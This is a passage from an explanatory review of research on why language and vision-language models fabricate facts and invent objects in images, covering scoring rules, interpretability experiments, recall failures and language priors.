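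The scoring rule can change which model looks better. On SimpleQA, according to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The scores below are calculated from these figures.

| Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions | o4-mini, points per 100 questions |
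|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 22 | 24 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −4 | −51 |
| 3 (t = 0.75) | −56 | −201 |

The newer model scores higher under any penalty above about 0.04 points. But it would have done better under both penalties by declining every question, because fewer than half of its answers were right. Nobody told either model about a penalty, though, and they might have answered less often if someone had.

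The incentive argument is plausible but largely untested. The paper supports it with a survey of scoring rules, but doesn't train models under different rules to see whether one fabricates less. Some tests already penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, for example, deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. The argument also assumes that a model can usefully estimate how likely its answers are to be right.

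### Recalling a fact and recognising a name

In the idealised Michael Jordan example, one attention head joined the parts of the name and another carried the answer to the end of the sentence. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found heads with similar roles in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They used activation patching, which meant running the model on a prompt about something familiar, such as a famous song, and copying its internal states, one at a time, into a run on an unfamiliar song. If a copied state moved the scores of the possible answers towards those of the first run, it carried information needed for the answer. Heads in the early layers joined the name, and heads in later layers picked out the requested attribute, such as the song's performer, and carried it forward.

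Those later heads pay much less attention to unfamiliar names, which suggests that something earlier in the model has already detected whether there is anything to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They asked the model for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for directions active for one group and inactive for the other.

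One direction was active for LeBron James, San Francisco and *12 Angry Men*, while another, the "unknown" direction, was active for "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and for "20 Angry Men". Both worked across all four kinds of entity, and the clearest directions of this kind were in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction was also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

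Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals in the chat version of the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made it refuse almost every time. Altering the weights so that no component could write to that direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise refused to discuss. The "unknown" direction also made the later heads attend less to the name, even for famous names, so it affects recall as well as refusal.

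The added vectors were about twice as long as the internal states they modified, so the directions may have weaker effects in normal use than in these experiments. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The directions came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat model, so post-training had apparently linked an existing signal of familiarity to the new behavior of refusing to answer.

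Researchers found a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's 2024 commercial model. When the model continues a text that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it invents an answer, pickleball. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, it replies that it has no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features, internal signals much like Ferrando and colleagues' directions, produces this refusal. These features appear to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When a user asks about Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball".

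Strengthening the known-answer features for Michael Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Weakening them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced a word such as "Hypothetical". However, the circuit is only part of the mechanism. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity.

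The same circuit may explain a fabrication that nobody induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them far enough made the model decline. For a less famous researcher, the model declined without any intervention. Karpathy's name was familiar to the model, but it could not supply a correct title. The features track familiarity with a person, which is a poor guide to whether the model has a particular fact about that person.

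A model can also answer a question even when its internal states indicate that the question is unanswerable. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* describes a probe, a small classifier trained on the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. The model itself abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

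### Neurons that predict fabrication

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to trace fabrication to individual neurons, the single units inside feed-forward layers. They collected right and wrong answers to trivia questions from six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and measured how much each neuron contributed while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from as few neurons as possible, and it needed fewer than one in a thousand. For Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time on trivia, against 68.4% for one built on the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, it reached 96.7%. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, the score on invented things was 43.1%, worse than with random neurons.

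Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of the neurons linked to wrong answers by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally accepted more false premises, such as that cats have feathers, and more often dropped a correct answer when a user objected. They also complied with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. If so, models fabricate partly because they fail to decline, as the default-refusal circuit also suggests. The neurons still predicted wrong answers in the base models, which fits the claim that fabrication begins in pretraining but does not show that the statistical argument explains why.

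A later study supports the claim that wrong answers can be predicted from neuron activity more than the claim that hallucination is located in particular neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the method on two 4-billion-parameter models and could again predict wrong answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons it selected in Gemma 3 4B, across three sets of questions, were closely correlated with neurons it had not selected, and no neuron was selected for all three sets. When a group of neurons carries nearly the same signal, this kind of classifier keeps one or two almost arbitrarily, so the selected neurons are not a distinct "hallucination centre".

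Switching off the selected neurons slightly reduced accuracy, which should have risen if these neurons caused fabrication. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in one model and by 0.9 percentage points on biomedical questions in the other. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Cavus and colleagues switched off every neuron that the classifier used, while Gao and colleagues changed only those that pointed towards a wrong answer.

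### Missing facts and failed recall

The statistical argument about birthdays concerns facts that a model never had a chance to learn. Models also make errors about facts that they can state correctly at other times. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every question six times. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as missing. If it was right all six times, they asked again with a different introduction to see whether it would then answer wrongly.

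The introduction to a question led models to give wrong answers on 4% to 24% of the facts they otherwise got right, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. The highest rates came from prompts that already contained three wrong answers to other questions, but even a request to be truthful and accurate produced errors on 4% to 12% of these facts. For example, Llama 3.1 8B normally gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

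A further instruction to be factual regardless of faults in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on facts the models had, but never more than 3.2% of the errors on facts they lacked. Part of this difference comes from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. The models had already correctly answered the questions about facts they had under another prompt, so almost any change of wording might restore some right answers.

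In a follow-up, *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) changed the models' internal states instead of the prompt. They computed the average difference between the states behind right answers and those behind wrong ones, and added it to the output of 48 attention heads. This gives the model no new information about the question, so it should help only if the answer is already in the weights. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on facts the models had and 5% to 7% of those on facts classed as missing.

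Some of those "missing" facts were probably present. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that the right answer can sit among a model's very unlikely outputs, and that reinforcement learning on the model's rare successes can make it the usual answer. Six attempts would miss many such facts, since a right answer with a 5% chance of appearing each time has about a 74% chance of not appearing in any of the six.

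Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, examining 13 models, including the commercial systems GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue or to answer a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the text, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club.

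By this measure, the strongest models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. Scale mainly improved storage. In the open Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor otherwise recoverable fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors.

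The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeded on all four questions. The passages averaged about 116 words and never contained the answer, but they could have helped a model infer it. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had stored when asked an ordinary question in the same direction as the text, and 74% when asked a reverse question.

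Other comparisons in the study are harder to attribute to the definitions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least-visited, a difference of 21 points. Reverse questions were generally harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it only had to choose from a list. When models trained to reason before answering were allowed to do so, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the questions needed several steps of reasoning, so the reasoning text seems to have helped the models find the fact.

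These findings limit what the theorem about singletons can explain. It may account well for errors about the birthdays of obscure people, which the training data barely mention, but most of the strongest models' errors on Wikipedia facts involved facts they had stored. The more general inequality holds for any base model, but it may explain little about errors on stored facts. A model that gives the right birthday a 5% chance will usually answer wrongly, but it still counts as accepting the right date because 5% is far above the threshold of 1/364. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, though, and missing facts may account for more of the errors on obscure ones.

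Failed recall also weakens the case for confidence thresholds. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the right one stored. In *HACK*, such cases made up 9% to 43% of the errors on facts the models had stored. A penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer would discourage a model from guessing when it is 60% sure, but would not stop one that is 95% sure of a wrong answer, such as the Arctic fox.

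## Where in a vision-language model does an invented object come from?

When a model invents a fork in a kitchen photograph, the encoder may have failed to capture that part of the image, or the projector may have distorted it. Or the language model may have received adequate image vectors and still produced "fork". Researchers have tested these possibilities mostly in open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and have found more than one source of error.

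### Encoder, projector and language model on their own

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined the components of LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder, CLIP, was trained to match images with captions. To test the language model alone, they replaced each POPE photograph with a list of the objects in it. The 7-billion-parameter version then answered 99.7% to 100% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 85% to 87% with the photographs.

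The language model therefore rarely invents an object when a text states what is there. This test is easy, though, because the model only has to check whether a word is in a list, and a complete list means it doesn't have to guess from what it expects to be there. The same model did much worse when the researchers supplied attributes and relations as text, answering 68% of the attribute questions and 63% of the relation questions correctly.

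CLIP alone made about as many errors as the whole system. The researchers gave it sentences such as "There is a fork in the image", one naming an object in the photograph and one naming an absent object, and it matched them to the photograph correctly 83% to 87% of the time. On the popular and adversarial versions of POPE, its accuracy was within one percentage point of LLaVA-1.5-7B's. The encoder's limits could therefore account for most of LLaVA's errors, although the two may fail on different photographs. LLaVA also has more detail to work with, because it receives a vector for each patch of the image, while CLIP's matching score uses a single vector for the whole image.

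The projector loses very little information, since simple classifiers trained to recognise what an image shows were at most 1.2 points less accurate on the vectors that leave it than on those that enter it. But the projected vectors hardly resemble the language model's vectors for a matching caption. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.03 and 0.06. Jing and colleagues suspect that this mismatch causes some hallucination, but a language model can learn to use vectors that are very different from those for words. When they trained the projector to bring the two closer, accuracy rose on some versions of POPE and fell on others, by about a point. On a test that involves the names of people and famous buildings, it rose from 78% to 84%. The projector may therefore matter more for connecting a picture with stored knowledge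 than for detecting objects.

### What training images teach a model to expect

Some objects often appear together in training data, and a model can learn to expect one when it sees the other. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, tested this with a benchmark, POPEv2. They used a black patch to cover one object in each of 500 photographs from the COCO training set, which is widely used to train these models. They then asked models whether the object was in the original photograph and whether it was in the patched one.

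LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 95% of the originals and also for 51% of the patched versions. The 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 was wrong on 35% of the patched versions. In the Qwen2-VL family, the error rate rose with size, from 6% at 2 billion parameters to 22% at 7 billion and 36% at 72 billion, so a larger language model did not help. Some of these answers are reasonable guesses, because a black patch in front of a woman typing probably does hide a laptop. Li and colleagues also conclude that models hallucinate more on images they saw in training, but these scores alone cannot establish that, because all the photographs came from a training set.

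To find where the error arises, Li and colleagues trained probes on ordinary photographs to detect, from the models' internal states, whether an object was present. On the patched photographs, the probes were right at least about 95% of the time, even in the last layers, while the model's own answers were right 81% of the time. The researchers therefore attribute the error to the output layer, which turns the final internal state into logits. They also found that this layer gave absent objects such as a TV or a laptop higher logits when the picture contained a remote control, which often appears with them.

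The gap between 95% and 81% is weaker evidence against the output layer than it looks. Each probe averages the internal states at many positions and learns to detect one kind of object, while the output layer uses only the state at the last position and has to score the whole vocabulary. The information could be present at the image positions but never reach the last position, and the fault would then lie in the layers before the output layer.

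Retraining only the output layer raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the patched photographs from 49% to 84%. But the published figures imply that the share of original photographs for which it answered "yes" fell from 95% to about 82%, so part of the gain came from answering "no" more often. The share of invented objects among those mentioned in LLaVA's captions fell from 25% to 18%, while Qwen2-VL-7B's share fell only from 9.8% to 9.4%. Changing the output layer can also compensate for a fault that arose earlier in the model, so the improvement doesn't show where the fault arose.

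### Why longer captions contain more invented objects

A longer caption gives a model more chances to be wrong, but this only partly explains invented objects, because they also tend to come later in a caption than real ones. Researchers often attribute their later position to errors and uncertainty that accumulate as the text grows.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tried to separate the effect of length from that of context in three early open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. In one experiment, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area. In another, they included two sentences describing the image in the prompt and asked for other details. Both changes made invented objects appear earlier as a fraction of the caption's length, and adding more description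 to the prompt made them appear earlier still.

Their explanation is that the model runs out of objects it can recognise but keeps writing towards a description that sounds complete. A model that has already mentioned the plate, the knife and the table, and then writes "There is also a", has to name something. If it recognises nothing new, the most plausible kitchen object gets the highest score.

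The cropping experiment is better evidence for this than the experiment that added sentences to the prompt. Adding sentences puts more text between the image and the caption, so an explanation based only on length would also predict earlier errors. Cropping leaves the text unchanged and reduces the number of things to describe, but it also cuts some objects in half, which makes them harder to recognise. Both experiments measured where inventions appear, not how many there are, so they don't show how much of the extra error in long captions comes from the model running out of things to describe.

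The invented objects follow patterns. When Zheng and colleagues gave each model five different prompts for the same image, about 70% of the invented mentions were of objects that appeared in at least two of the five answers. They also asked the models to imagine what might lie outside the frame. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, the imagined objects predicted fairly well which objects the model falsely reported inside the frame, but in MiniGPT-4 they predicted them poorly. When an image shows a plate, a model may therefore invent a fork because the two usually appear together.

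### Does the model look too little at the image?

Many proposed remedies are based on the assumption that a model invents objects because it attends too little to the picture. Researchers can measure attention directly. When an attention head gathers information for the next word, it gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to one. The share of the weight on the image vectors is the model's visual attention for that word.

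Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, compared 4,397 real and 1,842 invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. In layers 5 to 18 of the model's 32, visual attention was higher for real objects. It was higher for a randomly chosen real object than for a randomly chosen invented one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, studied the same model and found no systematic difference in layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is highest and most stable. They found the same in LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, each in its own range of layers. The two results are compatible if the difference exists only in earlier layers, although the supplement to Wang, Yang and colleagues' paper describes the curves for real and invented objects as highly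 similar throughout. Zheng and colleagues also tested visual attention as a detector of invented objects, but it was of little use, scoring 45% for LLaVA, 57% for Qwen-VL and 64% for MiniGPT-4 on the same scale.

Position in the caption may explain part of the difference in attention that Jiang and colleagues found. Invented objects come later in the caption, when the model's attention is divided between the image and more text, so low attention to the image could accompany invention without causing it. The attention account still has supporters, and Xie (2026), in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting*, reduced hallucination in five recent models with a method based on how visual attention differs between layers.

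Wang and colleagues then used the logit lens to get a rough reading of what the model had recognised in the image patches it attended to. The logit lens applies the model's output layer to an internal state from an earlier layer, in this case the state at an image position, and shows which words that state would favour. When LLaVA correctly mentioned a suitcase, the patches it attended to most gave fragments such as "suit" and "lug", the beginnings of "suitcase" and "luggage". When it invented a handbag, the patches it attended to showed folds of clothing, and the lens gave "bottle".

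To test whether those patches caused the invention, Wang and colleagues masked them in the image and had the model write the caption again. Sometimes the object disappeared, as the handbag did. They call these cases visual uncertainty, because an ambiguous region had led the model to a wrong object. In other cases the object stayed in the caption and the model's attention moved elsewhere. An invented microwave in a kitchen remained after the masking, although the logit lens had decoded the attended region as "vent". They attribute these cases to a contextual prior, an expectation that comes from the scene and the text. Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as contextual priors in 500 LLaVA-1.5-7B captions.

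The two-to-one ratio probably overstates the visual share, since a rewritten caption can lose an object simply because the new text happens to describe different things. In the handbag example, the new caption also mentioned a second car that the first had left out. The two causes can also operate together. A blurred, round, ceramic-looking patch is more likely to become a "bowl" in a kitchen than on a beach, so an ambiguous region may determine where the model makes an error, while its learned associations determine which word it produces.

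Other work supports both halves of the account. *Hallucinatory Image Tokens* (2025) reports that removing about 1.5% of the image tokens greatly reduces invented objects, which suggests that small regions often trigger them. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) shows that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families often attend to the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. In either case, more attention to the image might not help.

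### Leaving objects out and making them up

A model can also miss an object that is there. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) counts this as hallucination too, but argues that it has a different cause from inventing an object.

In Si and colleagues' example of omission, a person in the photograph holds a spoon, but the model answers "no" when asked whether there is one. The attention heads that normally locate objects had found the spoon, so they conclude that the model detected it but had too little confidence in that evidence to answer "yes". In their example of invention, the image shows a toilet and the model reports a sink. They argue that toilets and sinks appear together so often in training data that the model has learned to treat parts of a toilet as evidence of a sink.

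They then changed the model's attention. Increasing attention to the regions that already received the most made the model say "yes" more often, whether or not the object was there. Increasing attention to the regions that received the least made it say "no" more often. A single cause explains these results at least as well as two. If a model says "yes" whenever its evidence for an object passes some threshold, lowering that threshold reduces omissions and adds inventions, as with any detector.

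Visual contrastive decoding, which subtracts a model's scores for a distorted image from its scores for the original, showed the same trade-off on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The model missed fewer objects that were in the image but invented more that weren't, especially on adversarial POPE. This result would be expected if the method only lowered the model's threshold for saying that an object is present.

Si and colleagues' better evidence for a real difference is that the strongly attended regions tended to lie close together when the object was present and to be scattered when it was absent. That pattern could help to distinguish a missed spoon from an invented sink, which changing a threshold cannot do. Otherwise, the case for two separate causes is based largely on individual examples, and the measurements come from an old model.

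### Two sets of components in five models

Attention maps show which parts of an image a model attends to, but the model may make little use of that information. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, traces invented objects to particular attention heads that stop following the visual evidence at decisive steps. The broadest causal test is *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). It covers Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B and two sizes of InternVL3, which take in images in several ways.

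Liu and colleagues used activation patching on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions per model, with a noisy image in place of the unfamiliar song in Ferrando and colleagues' version. They saved the internal states from a normal run, added enough random noise to the image vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, and then repeated the noisy run, restoring one component at a time to its saved state. A component here is either all the attention heads of a layer or its feed-forward part. Its effect is

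effect = D(restored) − D(noisy),

where D is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. If D is 0 in the noisy run and 0.8 after the restoration, the component has an effect of 0.8 towards the right answer.

Liu and colleagues compared these effects when the model correctly answered questions about absent objects and when it wrongly said "yes". In each model, between 26 and 48 components had clearly different effects in the two cases. The researchers assign components with larger effects on correct answers to a "grounding pathway", mostly in the middle and later layers. They assign those with larger effects on wrong answers to a "hallucination pathway", mostly in early layers and near the two ends of the network. All five models showed this broad pattern, but the exact layers differed, even between the two InternVL3 models.

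On questions the model got wrong, the grounding components pushed towards the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the language prior had redirected them. But part of the reversal follows from the method, because the saved states came from a run that ended in the wrong answer, and restoring a component that carries the model's decision will tend to bring that answer back. The components could equally be passing on a misreading of the image.

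The noise removes the image but leaves the question intact. Restoring states that depend on the image pushes the model further towards "yes", which would not happen if an invented fork came from the question's wording alone. The picture therefore probably contributes to the error, perhaps by showing a kitchen, where a fork is likely.

Liu and colleagues then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying the output of its components by 0.5, or by 0.25 for Qwen3-VL. In LLaVA, where the pathway was spread over 30 components, they weakened only the ten strongest. The models said "yes" to absent objects 40% to 76% less often, and their overall accuracy fell by at most two percentage points.

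Accuracy stayed nearly constant, so other errors must have increased. Half the questions are about objects that are present, so we can calculate from the published figures how many of those objects the models missed.

| Model | "Yes" to absent objects | Accuracy | Present objects missed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12.0% → 26.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 7.6% → 21.6% |
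| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15.2% → 21.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 8.5% → 15.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18.0% → 20.0% |

In every model, misses rose by at least as much as inventions fell. In Llama-3.2-Vision, which had the 76% reduction, inventions fell by 14.0 points and misses rose by 14.4. Weakening the components therefore made the models answer "no" more often without making them better at telling present objects from absent ones. The components seem to favour "yes", which is a cause of invented objects in this kind of test.

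The effect depends on which components are weakened. Weakening the same number of random components slightly increased inventions in the three models tested, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance in all five. On AMBER, another benchmark, weakening the hallucination pathway reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three models, but noticeably reduced false claims about attributes in only two, by 17% and 23%. A general shift towards "no" should have reduced both, so mistakes about colour or number may have partly different causes. However, the right answer to every AMBER question in this test was "no", so the test could not show whether the models missed more objects.

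### Which causes depend on seeing?

Some of these causes exist only because the model has to process an image. An encoder can lose a small object or fail to distinguish a sink from part of a toilet, and the language model cannot recover details that never reached it. Other causes would also affect a text model, such as expectations about which objects belong together, a tendency to continue a description when there is nothing left to describe, and a bias towards answering "yes".

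He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, looked for this division by comparing models that differ in one part. They built pairs of images with different right answers, and a model had to get both right. Some pairs tested objects that a viewer would expect from the scene, and others tested objects that look alike. Moving from a 7-billion- to a 13-billion-parameter language model in LLaVA-1.6 raised the score for expected objects from 61.0% to 62.4% and left the score for similar objects unchanged. Raising the image resolution in LLaVA-1.5-7B helped more with similar objects (44.6% to 47.7%) than with expected ones (33.7% to 34.9%). These changes go in the predicted directions, but with only about 500 pairs, each amounts to a handful of images.

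He and colleagues also tested commercial models from 2025, which also made both kinds of error. GPT-5 was right on 71% of the pairs with expected objects and 76% of those with similar objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 65% and 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 59% and 63%. Newer systems may do much better, and we can't tell from these scores whether the errors have the same internal causes as in the small models.

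For the small models, the evidence supports the view that vision and language both contribute to many invented objects. The image supplies a scene and sometimes an ambiguous patch, and the language model names the object that usually belongs there. Detecting that a patch is too blurred to identify is a vision problem, but calling it a "fork" depends on what the model learned about kitchens, which it could have learned from text alone.

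## Do language priors override what the model sees?

According to the language-prior hypothesis, a vision-language model invents a fork because its training and the wording make "fork" likely, and this outweighs what the image shows. Expectation can decide the answer when the image gives the model little to go on, as with a blurred patch, or when the model has good evidence against that answer. Much of the support for the hypothesis fits both cases, but the model discards something it has detected only in the second.

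### Errors that a text-only model would also make

Rohrbach and colleagues tested the idea in 2018 with the two helper models from the broccoli example. They gave each invented object two scores. Image consistency was the probability that the image-only helper assigned to the object. Language consistency was 1 divided by the word's rank among the text-only helper's predictions. "Fork" was the top prediction, so it scored 1, while a word in fourth place would score 1/4.

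They then removed components from one captioning system, one at a time, and compared five versions. Depending on the version, 7.5% to 18.2% of the objects named were absent from the image. The versions that invented more objects made errors closer to the text-only helper's predictions, and those that invented fewer made errors closer to the image-only helper's. During training, one version's errors also shifted from resembling the text-only predictions to resembling the image-only ones.

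This is a correlation across a few small systems that predate the current design. An error that fits the sentence may also fit the picture. For example, forks appear beside plates in photographs as well as in captions.

### NoLan's two tests

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, looked for the cause of hallucination in LLaVA-1.5, using the version of POPE with randomly chosen absent objects. For each question LLaVA answered wrongly, they had its encoder, CLIP, compare the image with the phrase "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right on 83% of these questions. They conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that hallucination comes mainly from the language model's priors.

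Their other figures weaken this conclusion. CLIP's recall was 98.3% and its precision 83.7%. If p is the share of these questions about objects that were in the picture, CLIP missed 0.017p and wrongly reported 0.191p, so

accuracy = 1 − 0.017p − 0.191p = 0.83,

which gives a p of about 0.82. Most of the "hallucinations" were therefore objects that LLaVA had missed, and a rule that always answered "present" would have scored 82%. In the remaining 18% of cases, LLaVA had invented an object, and CLIP was right only about 15% of the time. The test suggests that the encoder often has evidence of objects that LLaVA overlooks. For invented objects, the encoder usually made the same mistake.

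The other test compared LLaVA's output probabilities with those that its language model produced from the question alone. The measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w)),

where p is the distribution with the image and q the distribution without it. The divergence is zero if the image changes nothing. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 when it didn't, so the image had less effect on the wrong answers. A strong prior would explain this, but so would a small or unclear object, which would barely change the output even if the prior were weak.

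### Pictures that contradict expectation

A better test uses pictures in which the expected answer is wrong and the correct one is visible. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) is the broadest study of this kind. It tested eleven open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters across eight architectures, including one that takes in image patches without a vision encoder.

Each test item, or conflict, pairs an image with a statement or question whose most likely answer is wrong for that image. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, where a model would expect a parrot. Vankadaru and DuTell collected 2,320 conflicts from existing datasets of strange scenes, recoloured objects and objects of unusual size. A conflict counted for a model only if the model preferred the expected answer without the image. Most of the results come from WHOOPS-AHA, a set of 500 strange scenes, of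 which 391 to 425 passed this filter, depending on the model.

The main measurement is the margin,

margin = z(image's answer) − z(prior's answer),

where z is the logit of the answer's first token. If the margin between "eagle" and "parrot" is 1.5, the model considers "eagle" about 4.5 times as likely. The same difference without the image, with the sign reversed, measures how strongly the model expects a parrot.

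With clean images, the models gave the answer shown in the image in 64% to 82% of conflicts and the answer favored by the language prior in the other 18% to 36%. The test included only items for which the prior favored a wrong answer.

### Image clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise to them, and fitted a formula for the odds that a model gives the image's answer:

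log-odds = a · log τ − b · π + c.

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which for a blur of width σ is 1/(1 + σ²), and π is the strength of the prior compared with the average item. The fitted weights a and b measure how much each matters. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22, and the model answered in line with the image in 73% of the clean conflicts. A blur with σ = 8 lowers the log-odds of such an answer by about 1.3, which would reduce that share to around 43%. A prior 3 logits stronger than average lowers the log-odds by 0.66, which would reduce the share to about 59%.

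The weights of the image and the prior were both clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models; in Gemma-3-12B, the weight of the prior was uncertain. The two effects also seem to add independently. In the seven models and model sizes tested with blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the image's share by 20 to 48 percentage points whether the prior was weak or strong. In three LLaVA-type models, the researchers changed the prior directly by putting extra text before the statement, and the answers moved in the predicted direction, so the prior has a causal effect on the answer.

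However, the formula explains only 3% to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how badly predicted probabilities match what happened, on items the researchers held back from the fit. Given one conflict in which the model followed the image and one in which it followed the prior, the formula would rank them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A strong prior makes override more likely, but it doesn't reliably predict which pictures a model will get wrong.

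The source of the priors is also unclear. Vankadaru and DuTell expected that counts from large text collections would correlate with the strength of colour priors at 0.3 or higher, but the correlations were between 0.07 and 0.18.

### Editing the eagle

The researchers next used a segmentation model to outline the object that contradicted the prior, then edited parts of each image. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits in ten of the eleven models. Greying it out lowered the margin more than greying out the rest of the image, while greying out an area of the same size elsewhere changed the margin by at most 0.13 logits. The models' answers therefore depended mainly on that object rather than on the surrounding scene.

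If the models followed the prior because they couldn't see the object clearly, making it clearer should have helped. It did when the researchers blurred the whole image and then restored only the object: answers matching the image became more common by 10 to 35 percentage points in all nine models tested. The researchers predicted that sharpening the object or raising its contrast would also help on clean images, but neither helped in any of the nine models. Enlarging the object or cropping the image to it didn't help overall either. These results suggest that poor visibility explains few of the errors on clean images, but they don't rule out that the encoder failed to recognise objects that were clearly visible.

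### The depth at which the image affects the answer

To find where colour evidence enters the answer, Vankadaru and DuTell ran each model on a clean image and replaced some of its internal states with those from a greyscale copy. They divided the layers into eight bands and replaced states in one band at a time, either at the image positions or at the last position, which produces the answer. If a replacement lowered the margin as much as the greyscale image itself did, the colour evidence had been in that band at the replaced positions.

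All of the evidence was at the image positions in the first band, and most of it was at the answer position in the last bands. The evidence has to reach the answer position before the model can use it. In these eleven models, the crossover happened 53% to 74% of the way through the network, or roughly between layers 17 and 24 in a 32-layer model.

The researchers also identified the 20 attention heads whose outputs most strongly favoured the image's answer. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had favoured the image in seven of the eight architectures, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. Most decisions did not change, so other components must also contribute.

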